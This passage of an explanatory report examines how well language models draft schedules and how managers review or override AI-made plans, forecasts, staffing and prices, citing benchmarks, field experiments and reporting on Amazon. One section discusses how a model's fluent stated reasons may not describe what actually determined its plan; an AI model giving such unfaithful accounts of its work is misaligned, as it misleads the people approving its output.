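In a later test, *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) gave nine language models thousands of invented scheduling problems, each with at least one valid solution. A model had to write the whole schedule in one reply, without running code or calling a solver. A separate program then checked the schedule against every rule, so the results did not depend on opinion.

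The simpler problems only had rules about task order. The harder ones added periods when a resource was unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that could not overlap. Half of the harder problems were abstract, and the other half described moving a data centre. Each set had 200 levels of difficulty, with each level adding one more rule about task order.

| Model | Valid schedules, task order only | Valid schedules, all kinds of rule |
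|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% |
| o3 | 95% | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 98% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 81% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | under 1% |

Jain and Wetter conclude that models struggle when different kinds of rule interact. That fits the results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 and o3 handled the abstract problems about as well with all the rules as they did with only rules about task order. Both did worse on the data-centre problems. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to harder levels, GPT-5 fell from 0.92 to 0.66 and o3 from 0.93 to 0.21. The data-centre problems had their own structure, with a single forklift and five steps for each rack of servers, so the realistic setting may not have caused the drop. Still, a firm should not assume that a model that does well on abstract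 problems will do well on its own projects.

One of the easiest data-centre problems shows how hard an invalid plan can be to spot. Two racks have to travel to a new building, and the only convoy is unavailable from minute 41 to minute 88 and again from minute 169 to minute 203. Neither rack can be ready before minute 41, so the first journey starts at minute 88. The journeys take 33 minutes for rack 1 and 58 for rack 2, or 91 in total, but the convoy is free for only 81 minutes, so one rack has to wait until minute 203. If rack 2 waits, it arrives at minute 261 and its 41-minute installation ends at minute 302, two minutes after its deadline.

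So rack 2 has to travel first. A plan that sends rack 1 first looks just as reasonable, and a manager would have to do these sums to see that it misses a deadline by two minutes. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o each failed at least four of the ten data-centre problems at this lowest level.

The models also failed in different ways. In most of the invalid schedules from GPT-5 (68%) and o3 (94%), the recorded fault was a task that started before an earlier one had finished. In nearly half of their failures, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scheduled tasks together that had to be kept apart. Task-order faults may be common partly because every level added another task-order rule.

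These failure rates are probably out of date. The share of valid schedules on the harder problems rose from under 1% with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 85% with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Newer models very likely do better, especially if they can run code. The program that checked these schedules would work equally well on a newer model's plans, so a firm can measure the improvement. Jain and Wetter only checked whether a schedule was valid, so a model could score perfectly with plans that finish much later than they should.

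The test also supplied every duration, whereas a model drafting a plan from a brief has to estimate them itself. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models from four families how long they would take to do each of 68 tasks. They overestimated by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds, and by a factor of five to ten when the work had several steps. The models may have been repeating how long such tasks take people, so they would not necessarily misjudge an electrician's work. The result matters more for a plan that gives some of the tasks to AI.

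### Reasons that may not explain the plan

A manager who cannot check the whole plan may look instead at the reasons given for it. If a solver produced the plan, software can test a reason by changing a constraint and solving again. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes the plan, and they may not describe what determined the dates.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) tested how well a range of models could divide computing jobs among machines. Only about half kept strictly to the constraints, but 18 gave coherent step-by-step reasoning. Some came close to the shortest possible schedule but underestimated data transfer times or overlooked a resource conflict. The study treats coherent reasoning as a strength even when it contains small errors, but such reasoning may make a manager less likely to look for errors before approving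 a plan.

These results do not show that the reasons were unfaithful. If a model leaves a transfer delay out of both its schedule and its explanation, the explanation may be an accurate account of a mistake. Testing for faithfulness requires changing the fact that the model cites. If the model puts A first and the stated reason is that B takes six days, the manager can change B to one day and D to six, then ask for a new plan, which should put C first. If the model still puts A first and gives another fluent reason, the original reason probably did not determine the order. One trial proves little, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

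For a single approval, a reason the manager can verify is useful even if it is not faithful, as Fok and Weld argued about explanations in general. Faithfulness matters more when she uses the reason to predict the next plan. If she believes the software always protects the longest follow-on task, she may stop checking whether it does.

Giving a language model an explicit rule could make its reasons easier to check. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) tested a model that made scheduling decisions during a simulated project. Some versions of the model had help from a rule that another program produced by repeatedly combining and selecting formulas. Most forms of help made projects shorter than they were without help. The version that worked through the rule explicitly did best when many tasks had to wait for others, though it had to process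 much more text.

A manager could, in principle, repeat that calculation and check whether the rule favours the chosen task. She might still not understand why the rule is a good one, because formulas produced this way can be long and obscure.

### Letting a solver do the scheduling

In the more promising arrangement, the manager describes the project in ordinary words, the language model translates the description into constraints and an objective, and a solver finds the schedule. Some systems divide the work in the same way to explain a solver's plan. The solver deals with clashes and deadlines, so most of the remaining risk is that the model translates the description incorrectly.

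*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) had language models write 162 programs for a solver to produce factory schedules, and compared each result with a reference schedule. Only 58 programs matched the reference as first written. The others returned no schedule, mostly because of coding errors. These failures are inconvenient but safe, because a manager who gets an error message has no bad plan to approve.

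The researchers then repaired the coding errors without changing the problem description. After the repairs, 121 programs matched the reference, but seven returned valid but worse schedules. Most of the seven were 2% to 8% worse, and one was twice as bad. About one in 18 of the returned schedules therefore had a hidden flaw. The researchers could see these flaws because they had a reference schedule, which a manager does not have.

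A translation can add an unnecessary rule or leave out a necessary one. If the model adds a rule to the refit that keeps each electrician on one floor, the solver may return a plan that works but takes longer than it should. If the model leaves out the rule that wiring comes before plaster, the solver may return a plan that nobody could carry out. In both cases the solver can correctly report that it has found the best plan, because it applies only the rules in the program.

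*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) tested whether language models could read a written change of plan for construction robots and pick out details such as a new task duration. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models were right nearly 98% of the time, while Claude models generally scored between 70% and 80%. Those models are now old, but even at 98%, one detail in 50 would be wrong, and the solver would build a consistent schedule around it. A manager can catch such an error fairly easily if the software shows the number it extracted beside her own words, but she has little chance if she sees only the finished schedule.

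### What people do when an agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out steps itself using tools such as a booking service or a payment system. Some agents write a plan first and wait for a person to approve it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review such plans.

The 248 participants were online workers, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulation. Each participant handled six everyday tasks, and the agent's plans were sound for three of them and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

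The table covers the people who could not edit. The middle column shows how many trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, given as a range where the two groups differed. The last column shows how often the task succeeded when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
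| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the researchers rated the credit card plan as flawed even though it usually worked. The currency task is the clearest failure. One step of its plan contained two transactions, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan looked sound to anyone who had forgotten it.

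Editing the plans helped only a little. On the currency task, it raised success from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the three tasks with sound plans, people often made the plan worse. When the agent acted without supervision, editing lowered success in setting the alarms from 95% to 75%. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, which may explain some of the damage. Participants also found editing mentally demanding and frustrating.

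Approving plans had a different weakness in the Japan trip task. The plan was sound, but the agent then often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, which no review of the plan could have caught. When people could check each action, success rose from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and check the actions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone, which was not a reliable difference.

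A project manager would probably notice more than these workers did, because she knows her project better than they knew an invented credit card and has more at stake than a bonus of five pence for a good plan or a correct result. But their tasks needed no more than four actions each, and a project plan may have 175 activities. Newer agents also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so a manager would see flawed plans less often and might get out of the habit of looking for them.

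### More plans than people can read

The consultant in Barcaui and Monat's study took three weeks to write one plan. If software can draft a new plan whenever a delivery is late, a manager may have to read many more plans in the same amount of time.

Programmers have already reached this point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

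Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not explain all of the rise. When the researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was an increase by a factor of 1.46.

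The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

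For every 100 pull requests the team produced before the change, it later produced about 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may still have read those carefully, but the steady three a month suggests that they did not find more time for detailed review when there was more to review. The company also caused much of this change itself by starting to send some work through AI review and automatic approval.

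The researchers found no evidence that quality suffered. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss faults that take longer to appear. The company's target counted only completed pull requests, so the company would have appeared to succeed even if the thinner review had let serious errors through.

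Code review is only an analogy for reviewing project plans. Developers can run automated tests before they approve a change, and they can often undo a bad one quickly. A manager cannot try out the refit with three electricians first, and reversing the decision costs money once the crew has moved and the client has a finish date. The typical pull request in April 2026 was also only 61 lines long, whereas changing one task in a project can move dozens of others.

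Some of the differences favour the manager. She is unlikely to review nearly as many plans as a busy reviewer does pull requests. Software can also check exactly whether a schedule follows its stated rules, while the company relied on AI reviewers whose reliability researchers are only starting to test. This would free her to look for what the rules leave out, such as the old cabling in the refit. But she would need to read the plan carefully, and if the software redrafts it every night, she may have time to do that for only a few of the thirty versions she approves each month.

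## What happens when managers override AI staffing and scheduling decisions?

Managers can improve an AI-made staff schedule by changing it. The main evidence comes from *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022), which studied how managers' overrides affected store performance at a grocery retailer with more than 500 stores. The retailer used commercial software to forecast demand and schedule staff. Kwon's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), includes the study and describes it as an examination of how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the software. This description suggests that overrides can help, but it doesn't give the size of the effect or rule out overrides that do harm.

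The study's focus has shifted through revisions. In 2022 the researchers asked how overrides affect store performance. According to the summary in Harvard Business School's *Publications*, by April 2024 they had five years of the retailer's administrative data and were asking whether head office should let managers override the software at all. The 2026 version, cited in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, was retitled *Human-Algorithm Interactions in Labor Scheduling Decisions*, dropping the mention of demand forecasting. It was still a working paper, so its conclusions may change again.

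Overrides can improve a schedule and still lose the firm money, because they take up managers' time. If overrides earn a store an extra $100 a week but take three hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, the store loses $20 a week by allowing them. Forbidding overrides can also do harm, for example if managers stop telling head office that an employee's hours have changed.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is also an imperfect measure of a good schedule, because an override can lower productivity and still raise profit. Suppose a store sells $12,000 of goods with 60 hours of labour, or $200 an hour. The manager adds 10 hours and sales rise to $13,000, or about $186 an hour. If the store keeps 30% of the extra sales and pays $20 an hour, it gains $300 and spends $200, so the override adds $100 in profit.

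In another chapter of Kwon's dissertation, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand, but can make employees late or absent more often. A manager who keeps someone on her usual mornings may therefore get a schedule that scores worse in the software but works better in the store. Rearranging the week at the last minute may improve the score but lead to more lateness and absence.

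Store managers can learn from week to week which of their changes work, whereas a project manager may make a particular override only once. But a one-off project probably involves more facts that are missing from the software's data, which gives the project manager more reasons to override it.

### Overrides that correct the data

Some overrides reflect problems with the software's data more than with its method. Kwon, Moreno and Raman (2025) examine this in a separate working paper, *The Impact of Input Inaccuracy on Leveraging AI Tools*, using evidence from algorithmic labour scheduling.

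Suppose the scheduling software lists Priya as free on Saturdays, but she has told her manager that she now has classes then. The software schedules her for Saturday, so the manager gives that shift to Tom. This would put Tom over his weekly hours, so the manager gives his Monday shift to Priya. The wrong record will lead to two changed shifts every week until someone corrects it. After a year, that would be 104 changes that look like disagreements with the algorithm, even though its schedules were correct given the data it had.

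Errors of this kind are another reason a high override rate can mislead. *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post by the scheduling software vendor Indeavor, cites a study in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of 99 million shifts. Indeavor attributes the figure to a Harvard business write-up without naming the study, so it may or may not come from Kwon, Moreno and Raman. Indeavor treats the figure as a sign of inaccurate inputs, a problem its own product is meant to solve. But the 84% could include many small changes, such as starting a shift fifteen minutes later, and many changes that followed from other changes.

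Wrong inputs also make the original schedule harder to judge. If the manager had left Priya on the Saturday schedule, the store would have been one person short. A fair comparison therefore sets the manager's schedule against a Saturday without Priya, not the fully staffed Saturday the software calculated.

### The schedule that nobody sees in action

Once a manager changes a schedule, nobody sees how the original would have performed. Comparing the schedules she changed with those she left alone does not solve this problem, because she had reasons for changing some and not others.

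Suppose a store manager keeps the software's schedule on 80 ordinary days and changes it on 20 days when something goes wrong, such as a late delivery.

| Kind of day | Days | Sales per labour hour, original schedule | Sales per labour hour, her schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | $200 | Not tried |
| Disrupted | 20 | $150, but nobody sees this | $165 |

Overrides raised the store's sales by $15 an hour. Bad days led to both the overrides and the low sales, which were $165 an hour with overrides and would have been $150 without them. The store's records don't include that $150, only the $165 and the $200 an hour it made when there were no overrides, so overrides appear to reduce sales by $35 an hour.

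The error can also make an override look more useful than it was. If the manager adds staff for every street festival, sales on those days will be high even if the extra staff have nothing to do.

A firm might try to fill the gap by using the software to score both schedules. If the original schedule was optimal, the manager's version can never score higher. The solver has no record of the late delivery, so it would count the changes she made for it only as a loss. A firm that used this test would conclude that its managers' overrides always do harm or, at best, make no difference.

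### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million employees at 20 US retail chains. To find which of 166 schedule features predicted who would leave, they used LASSO regression, which discards most candidate variables and keeps the few that predict best.

Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice of schedules lost about 5% of their staff a month, compared with 7% to 8% at chains that gave less than a week. But one chain with 12 days' notice lost under 4%, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice as many. Longer notice may not explain the lower turnover, because a chain that gives more notice may also pay more. Turnover may also cause short notice, because managers have to rewrite schedules when people keep leaving. Gallino and Apaolaza are therefore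 too generous in calling their analysis a "truth detector". Having data on 280 million shifts doesn't remove this problem, and there are only 20 chains for comparing company policies. The researchers advise firms to test changes with randomised trials or phased introductions before extending them.

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes what some managers do but not others. Fair workweek laws are a possible example. In many coastal US cities, they require employers to give at least two weeks' notice of schedules and to compensate staff for late changes, which makes late overrides more expensive. Suppose sales per labour hour fall from $200 to $194 in stores covered by such a law, and from $198 to $197 in similar stores nearby. The $1 fall nearby is an estimate of what would have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a $5 fall.

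That would suggest the late overrides had been worth making, if the law affected sales only by reducing them. But longer notice would probably affect sales too, because it could help staff arrive on time and so hide part of the loss from fewer overrides. The result would also apply only to the overrides that the law discouraged. Managers would still make the most urgent changes and pay the compensation, so the comparison would provide little evidence about the value of those changes.

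A randomised trial avoids the problem of managers' reasons by selecting at random which changes take effect. In one design, managers submit their changes as usual and the software carries out a random half of them. In the example of the disrupted days, that would be about ten of the twenty changes. The days with changes would average around $165 an hour and the days without around $150, which shows the $15 gain. Ten days of each are too few to rule out luck, but 500 such stores would provide 10,000 changes.

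Another design lets managers make overrides in only half of the stores. It measures the effect of allowing overrides, including the time managers spend on changes and what they do when they lose the power to make them. This is closer to the question Kwon and colleagues were asking by 2024.

Trials also have limits. If the software blocks a change in one part of a store, staff elsewhere may have to help out, so the trial should randomise whole stores or whole days. A six-week trial will miss people who resign after six months. A firm must also exempt changes that managers make for safety, so the trial cannot measure their value. A contractor with ten refits a year would need many years to collect enough overrides.

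### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

At Amazon, the unseen results of the option not taken became part of an argument for taking power away from managers. Business Insider reported this in June and July 2026, based on internal documents and messages. The June report covered Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that recalculates a warehouse's staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. That is about 200 rounds of recommendations in a ten-hour shift.

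According to Shopifreaks' summary of the report, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected savings seem to be mainly wages. Amazon said the figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

In July, Business Insider reported that some managers were ignoring the recommendations, finding ways around them or asking engineers to turn the automation off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, describes an exchange soon after Amazon first tested enforcement. A warehouse manager asked the team to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. A few minutes later, a product manager replied that they would suspend enforcement for now.

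Many of the managers' complaints concerned information the software lacked about conditions on the warehouse floor. They said it recommended cutting staff after brief dips in the number of packages, a plausible fault in a system that recalculates every three minutes. It took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. Workers also could not take on new tasks while systems synchronised. One manager complained that the automated moves left packages circulating around the building instead of going through the first time.

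Another manager asked whether the software knew that Henry, who was tall and heavy, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was small and 67. A supervisor who has watched both work may well know something about their speed that the software doesn't, but one who judges by age, sex and size may be wrong about Henrietta. The records don't show whether an override was based on experience or prejudice.

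Some managers, less defensibly, wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect those areas' productivity. If an area needs 10 people and its manager keeps 12, her area may do well while a neighboring one falls behind. Amazon's documents also described overstaffing, loopholes and changes to time records that hid hours. The overrides were therefore probably a mixture of useful corrections, mistakes and self-protection.

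Amazon concluded in its documents that good recommendations are necessary but not enough, because overrides and old habits undermine even the best models. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), the company's roadmaps set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026, with fewer manual interventions and limits on how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations.

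Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of the July article was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology in a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that it was adjusting the software based on feedback before deciding on a wider rollout. As HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* also reports, the company said the documents came from an early phase and did not represent how the system works now. It added that only a few managers had used the message channel, which existed to collect feedback on the pilot.

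Managers who were happy with the recommendations had little reason to write in such a channel, so the messages show that some managers had specific objections, but not how common those objections were. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* and articles in other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same report and add no independent confirmation.

Amazon's statement that managers still decide is compatible with a plan to restrict them later. It is harder to reconcile with the case of a manager who had to ask a product team to lift enforcement, because under the test settings the final decision was not entirely that manager's.

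### Does measuring accuracy require enforcement?

A company can usually measure a forecast's accuracy even when managers override the algorithm's decisions, although one of the Amazon documents claimed that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Full Facility Load Balancing, for example, forecasts package volumes, according to a summary by goargulaainews (2026). If it predicts 9,000 packages in an hour and 9,600 arrive, the forecast was 600 too low wherever the manager put her staff. This doesn't hold when staffing affects how many packages arrive, for example because an understaffed area sends packages round again.

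The claim is stronger for staffing recommendations. If managers change all of them, none is tested, and if managers change only some, the unchanged ones are not a fair sample. Unrecorded hours make the problem worse. If the software recommends 10 people and the manager uses 12, but the time records show 10, the recommendation gets credit for work that took 12.

If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would see how its warehouses performed under the software's staffing, but no longer how they would have performed with the managers' changes. It could compare the results with the previous year's, but package volumes and the software would have changed since then. Stricter limits might also encourage managers to hide more hours.

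Amazon could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly selected shifts and let managers override them on the others. Other companies have run experiments on overrides. For example, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the effect of managers' price overrides at the online retailer Zalando.

Managers in such a trial could still have an emergency stop if Amazon analysed the results correctly. If Amazon enforced the recommendations on 100 shifts and managers stopped the enforcement on 15 of them, those 15 would have to stay in the enforcement group. Removing them would exclude the shifts on which the software caused the most trouble and make enforcement look better than it was.

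A useful trial of hard enforcement would measure outcomes that enforcement does not change automatically, such as late packages, hours actually worked and injuries. Amazon's measures of success for 2026 included a reduction in manual interventions. Hard enforcement would achieve that immediately by blocking them, even if the warehouses handled packages more slowly.

### When an override pays

A single override saves money if it avoids more cost than it causes. In the four-task project, the solver puts task A first so that the project ends on day 8 rather than day 12. Suppose the contract carries a $50,000 penalty if task D ends after day 5, and each day of project delay costs $10,000. The manager knows about the penalty, but nobody has entered it into the software.

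| Order | D ends | Penalty | Project ends | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | Day 7 | $50,000 | Day 8 | $0 | $50,000 |
| C first | Day 5 | $0 | Day 12 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Overriding the plan to put C first costs $40,000 in delay but avoids the $50,000 penalty, so the firm is $10,000 better off. If the manager has misremembered the contract and there is no penalty, the same override costs the firm $40,000.

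The override costs $40,000 whether or not the penalty exists, so it saves a net $10,000 if she is right about the $50,000 penalty and loses $40,000 if she is wrong. To break even on average, she needs to be 80% sure that the penalty exists. At 70%, she is more likely than not to be right, but the override would still lose $5,000 on average (0.7 × $50,000 − $40,000).

At 70%, she should keep the solver's plan unless she can find out more. Checking the contract would be worth up to $7,000 to the firm, because there is a 70% chance it would lead to an override that saves $10,000. If checking takes ten minutes, she should do it before changing anything.

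How sure a manager needs to be of the penalty on task D also depends on the rest of the plan, such as how long task B takes. If B takes 3 days instead of 6, the project ends on day 7 with A first and on day 9 with C first. The delay then costs only $20,000, so the override breaks even when the penalty is 40% likely. A manager who is 70% sure of the penalty and has no time to check further should now put C first.

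Suppose the penalty exists and she puts C first. The firm's records will show that the project finished four days later than the software planned, but not the penalty the firm avoided. Anyone reviewing only finish dates would therefore count a good override as a $40,000 mistake.

Unlike a retailer that wants to know whether extra staff increased Saturday's sales, the firm here doesn't need a trial to check whether the manager's reason was sound, because it can read the contract. It can then recalculate both task orders using the tasks' actual durations, although any durations that depend on the order would remain uncertain.

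Instead of overriding the plan by hand, the manager can add the penalty to the solver's objective. The solver would then put C first. If she only swaps the tasks and the software redrafts the plan that night, it may put A first again, because the penalty is still missing from its data.

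## What happens when managers override AI forecasts, stock and price recommendations?

A shop manager who orders more stock than the software recommends commits the firm's money on her own judgement, as does a project manager who raises the software's estimate for a job. But a retail chain can measure within months what the overrides earned or lost, by following the software in some shops and the managers in others.

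The best measurements come from shops, bakeries and an online fashion retailer, and none concerns a project budget. The difference matters because a budget can influence what a job costs, while a sales forecast has little influence on what customers want. If the manager of the office refit raises the electrical work from 480 hours to 640, the electricians may take 640 hours even if the job needs fewer, and her override will appear correct.

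### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged underperforming parts for removal from the shelves, but its buyers could override the software and keep them. The buyers did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from Kushwaha's university, George Mason. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer ignored the buyers' overrides in randomly selected stores and honoured them in the rest.

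Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Keeping a part in stock can lose money because unsold parts tie up cash and shelf space. Suppose a part earns $30 per sale and costs $10 a year to keep. A store that sells one every two years makes $5 a year, but a store that sells one every five years loses $4 a year.

For new parts whose sales were still growing, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was a loss because the vast majority of parts were past that stage. The researchers suggest the software had too little sales history to judge new parts, while buyers had private information from suppliers. Those suppliers also sell to carmakers' dealerships, which handle repairs under warranty, so they see early which parts are in demand. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often discuss this demand, but the trial did not test whether those conversations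 caused the gain.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), buyers could change the sales forecast used by a stock algorithm, and their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The chain may well be the same retailer as in the earlier experiment, since George Mason University reported that the researchers were planning further experiments with that retailer.

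The results probably differ partly because buyers in the earlier trial overruled the final decision, while those in the later one corrected a number that the algorithm then used to work out what to stock. A project manager often has the same choice: she can write a fourth electrician into the plan, or she can change an estimate from 480 hours to 640 and let the software recalculate the staff, dates and cost. But the earlier trial included only parts that the software had recommended removing, so the buyers had fewer chances to improve the stocking of a strong seller. The two results therefore do not prove that correcting an input is better than overruling a decision.

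The later experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 buyers, also showed that the gains were uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin and found that about two-thirds of the net gain came from the top tenth. In three of the four lowest tenths, the buyers' changes reduced profit, although the evidence for one of the three was weak. Buyers could have left the forecasts for most low-margin items unchanged without losing profit, but among established products they changed 79% of the low-margin forecasts and 82% of the high-margin ones.

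The results again differed for new products. The buyers' changes cut the average squared forecast error by about 60% for products in their growth stage and by almost nothing for established ones.

### What 48% and 53% measure at a parts retailer

Another study of a car parts retailer counted how many overrides were justified. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues report that managers overrode about 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category, and that 53% of all decisions were right. The 53% includes both correct overrides and recommendations that managers rightly accepted, so it is not the share of overrides that were right.

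The article also reports that managers made needless overrides in 38% of decisions and failed to make a useful one in about 10%.

| | Override not justified | Override justified |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepted the recommendation | 43% | 10% |
| Manager overrode it | 38% | 10% |

The total is slightly over 100% because of rounding. About one override in five was justified (10 out of 48). If the software was right whenever an override was unjustified, accepting every recommendation would have made about 81% of decisions right instead of 53%. The managers resemble the second manager in the invented example of 100 recommendations, who mostly changed the sound ones.

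The study's test of a good decision may make the managers look worse than they were. *AI or human decisions* (AICPA & CIMA, 2024), a summary by the accounting bodies that commissioned the study, explains that an override counted as good if it anticipated a change in the software's own estimate of how likely the part was to sell within three months. A manager who stocked a part was therefore counted as right if the software later raised its estimate. But if she acted on information that the software never received, her override could count as a mistake even if the part sold.

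### Grocery and bakery forecasts

Managers who rarely override forecasts may also gain nothing. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl analysed 30 million forecasts of daily sales in a large European grocer's shops. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that only half of their changes were improvements. On average, the changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Planners often adjusted for the weather or a discount that the software had already taken into account.

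Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) found much the same in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The result was worse in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023), which followed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months and found that overrides increased the forecast error.

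A manager who adjusts forecasts in the right direction slightly more than half the time can still make them worse if accuracy is measured by squared error, which forecasters often use and which gives large misses more weight. Suppose the software's estimates for electrical jobs are always 40 hours too high or 40 hours too low, equally often, and the manager moves each estimate by 40 hours in the direction she thinks best. If she is right, the error disappears, and if she is wrong, it doubles to 80 hours. Without her changes, the average squared error is 1,600 (40²). With them, it is 6,400 (80²) times the share of jobs she gets wrong, so she has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve the forecasts. If she moves each estimate by only 20 hours, the threshold falls to 62.5%. If the firm cares only about the average size of the errors, the threshold is 50% in both cases.

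Kesavan and colleagues' general rule is that a manager's changes reduce the noise in a forecast only if their covariance with the software's errors is negative and larger in magnitude than half the variance the changes add. She has to raise the forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high often enough to make up for her own mistakes. In their experiment, the buyers' changes added a variance of about 2,361 but removed about 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, a net reduction of about 1,768. A manager with useful private information can still fail to reduce the noise if she also makes many changes that aren't based on it.

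### Discounts at Zara and Zalando

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined end-of-season sales at the fashion retailer Zara. The software recommended weekly prices that would maximise revenue, and one manager in each country made the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised sale revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers overrode its recommendations in 39% of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores and in about 54% where franchisees owned them.

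When Zara's managers overrode the software, they often cut a price that it had recommended keeping. The median weekly price cut was zero in the software's recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions. Before Zara had the software, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they seem to have kept the habit. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that the stock would last.

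Discounting to clear stock can reduce revenue. If 60 of the last 100 coats would sell at €50 and all 100 would sell at €25, the higher price brings in €3,000 and the lower one €2,500. The managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so if their discounts did reduce revenue, they also earned less.

In 2011, Zara added a revenue measure to the managers' screen, with no clear effect. In 2012, it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, so they could judge whether the current figure was good. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to the trend among managers of Zara's own stores. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but this does not show that the change caused the improvement, and the researchers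 did not measure what individual overrides earned or lost.

The fashion retailer Zalando measured the effect of managers' overrides by blocking some at random. Its algorithm sets discounts, and managers can increase them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers changed about 7% of daily prices. The managers know the fashion trends, but they have to set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country.

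One experiment, with about 33,000 products in 12 countries, blocked price overrides for 15 days. It tested only the half of the overrides that the company expected to do worst, based on predicted profit margins. Blocking these raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because these products earned little to begin with, and some were losing money.

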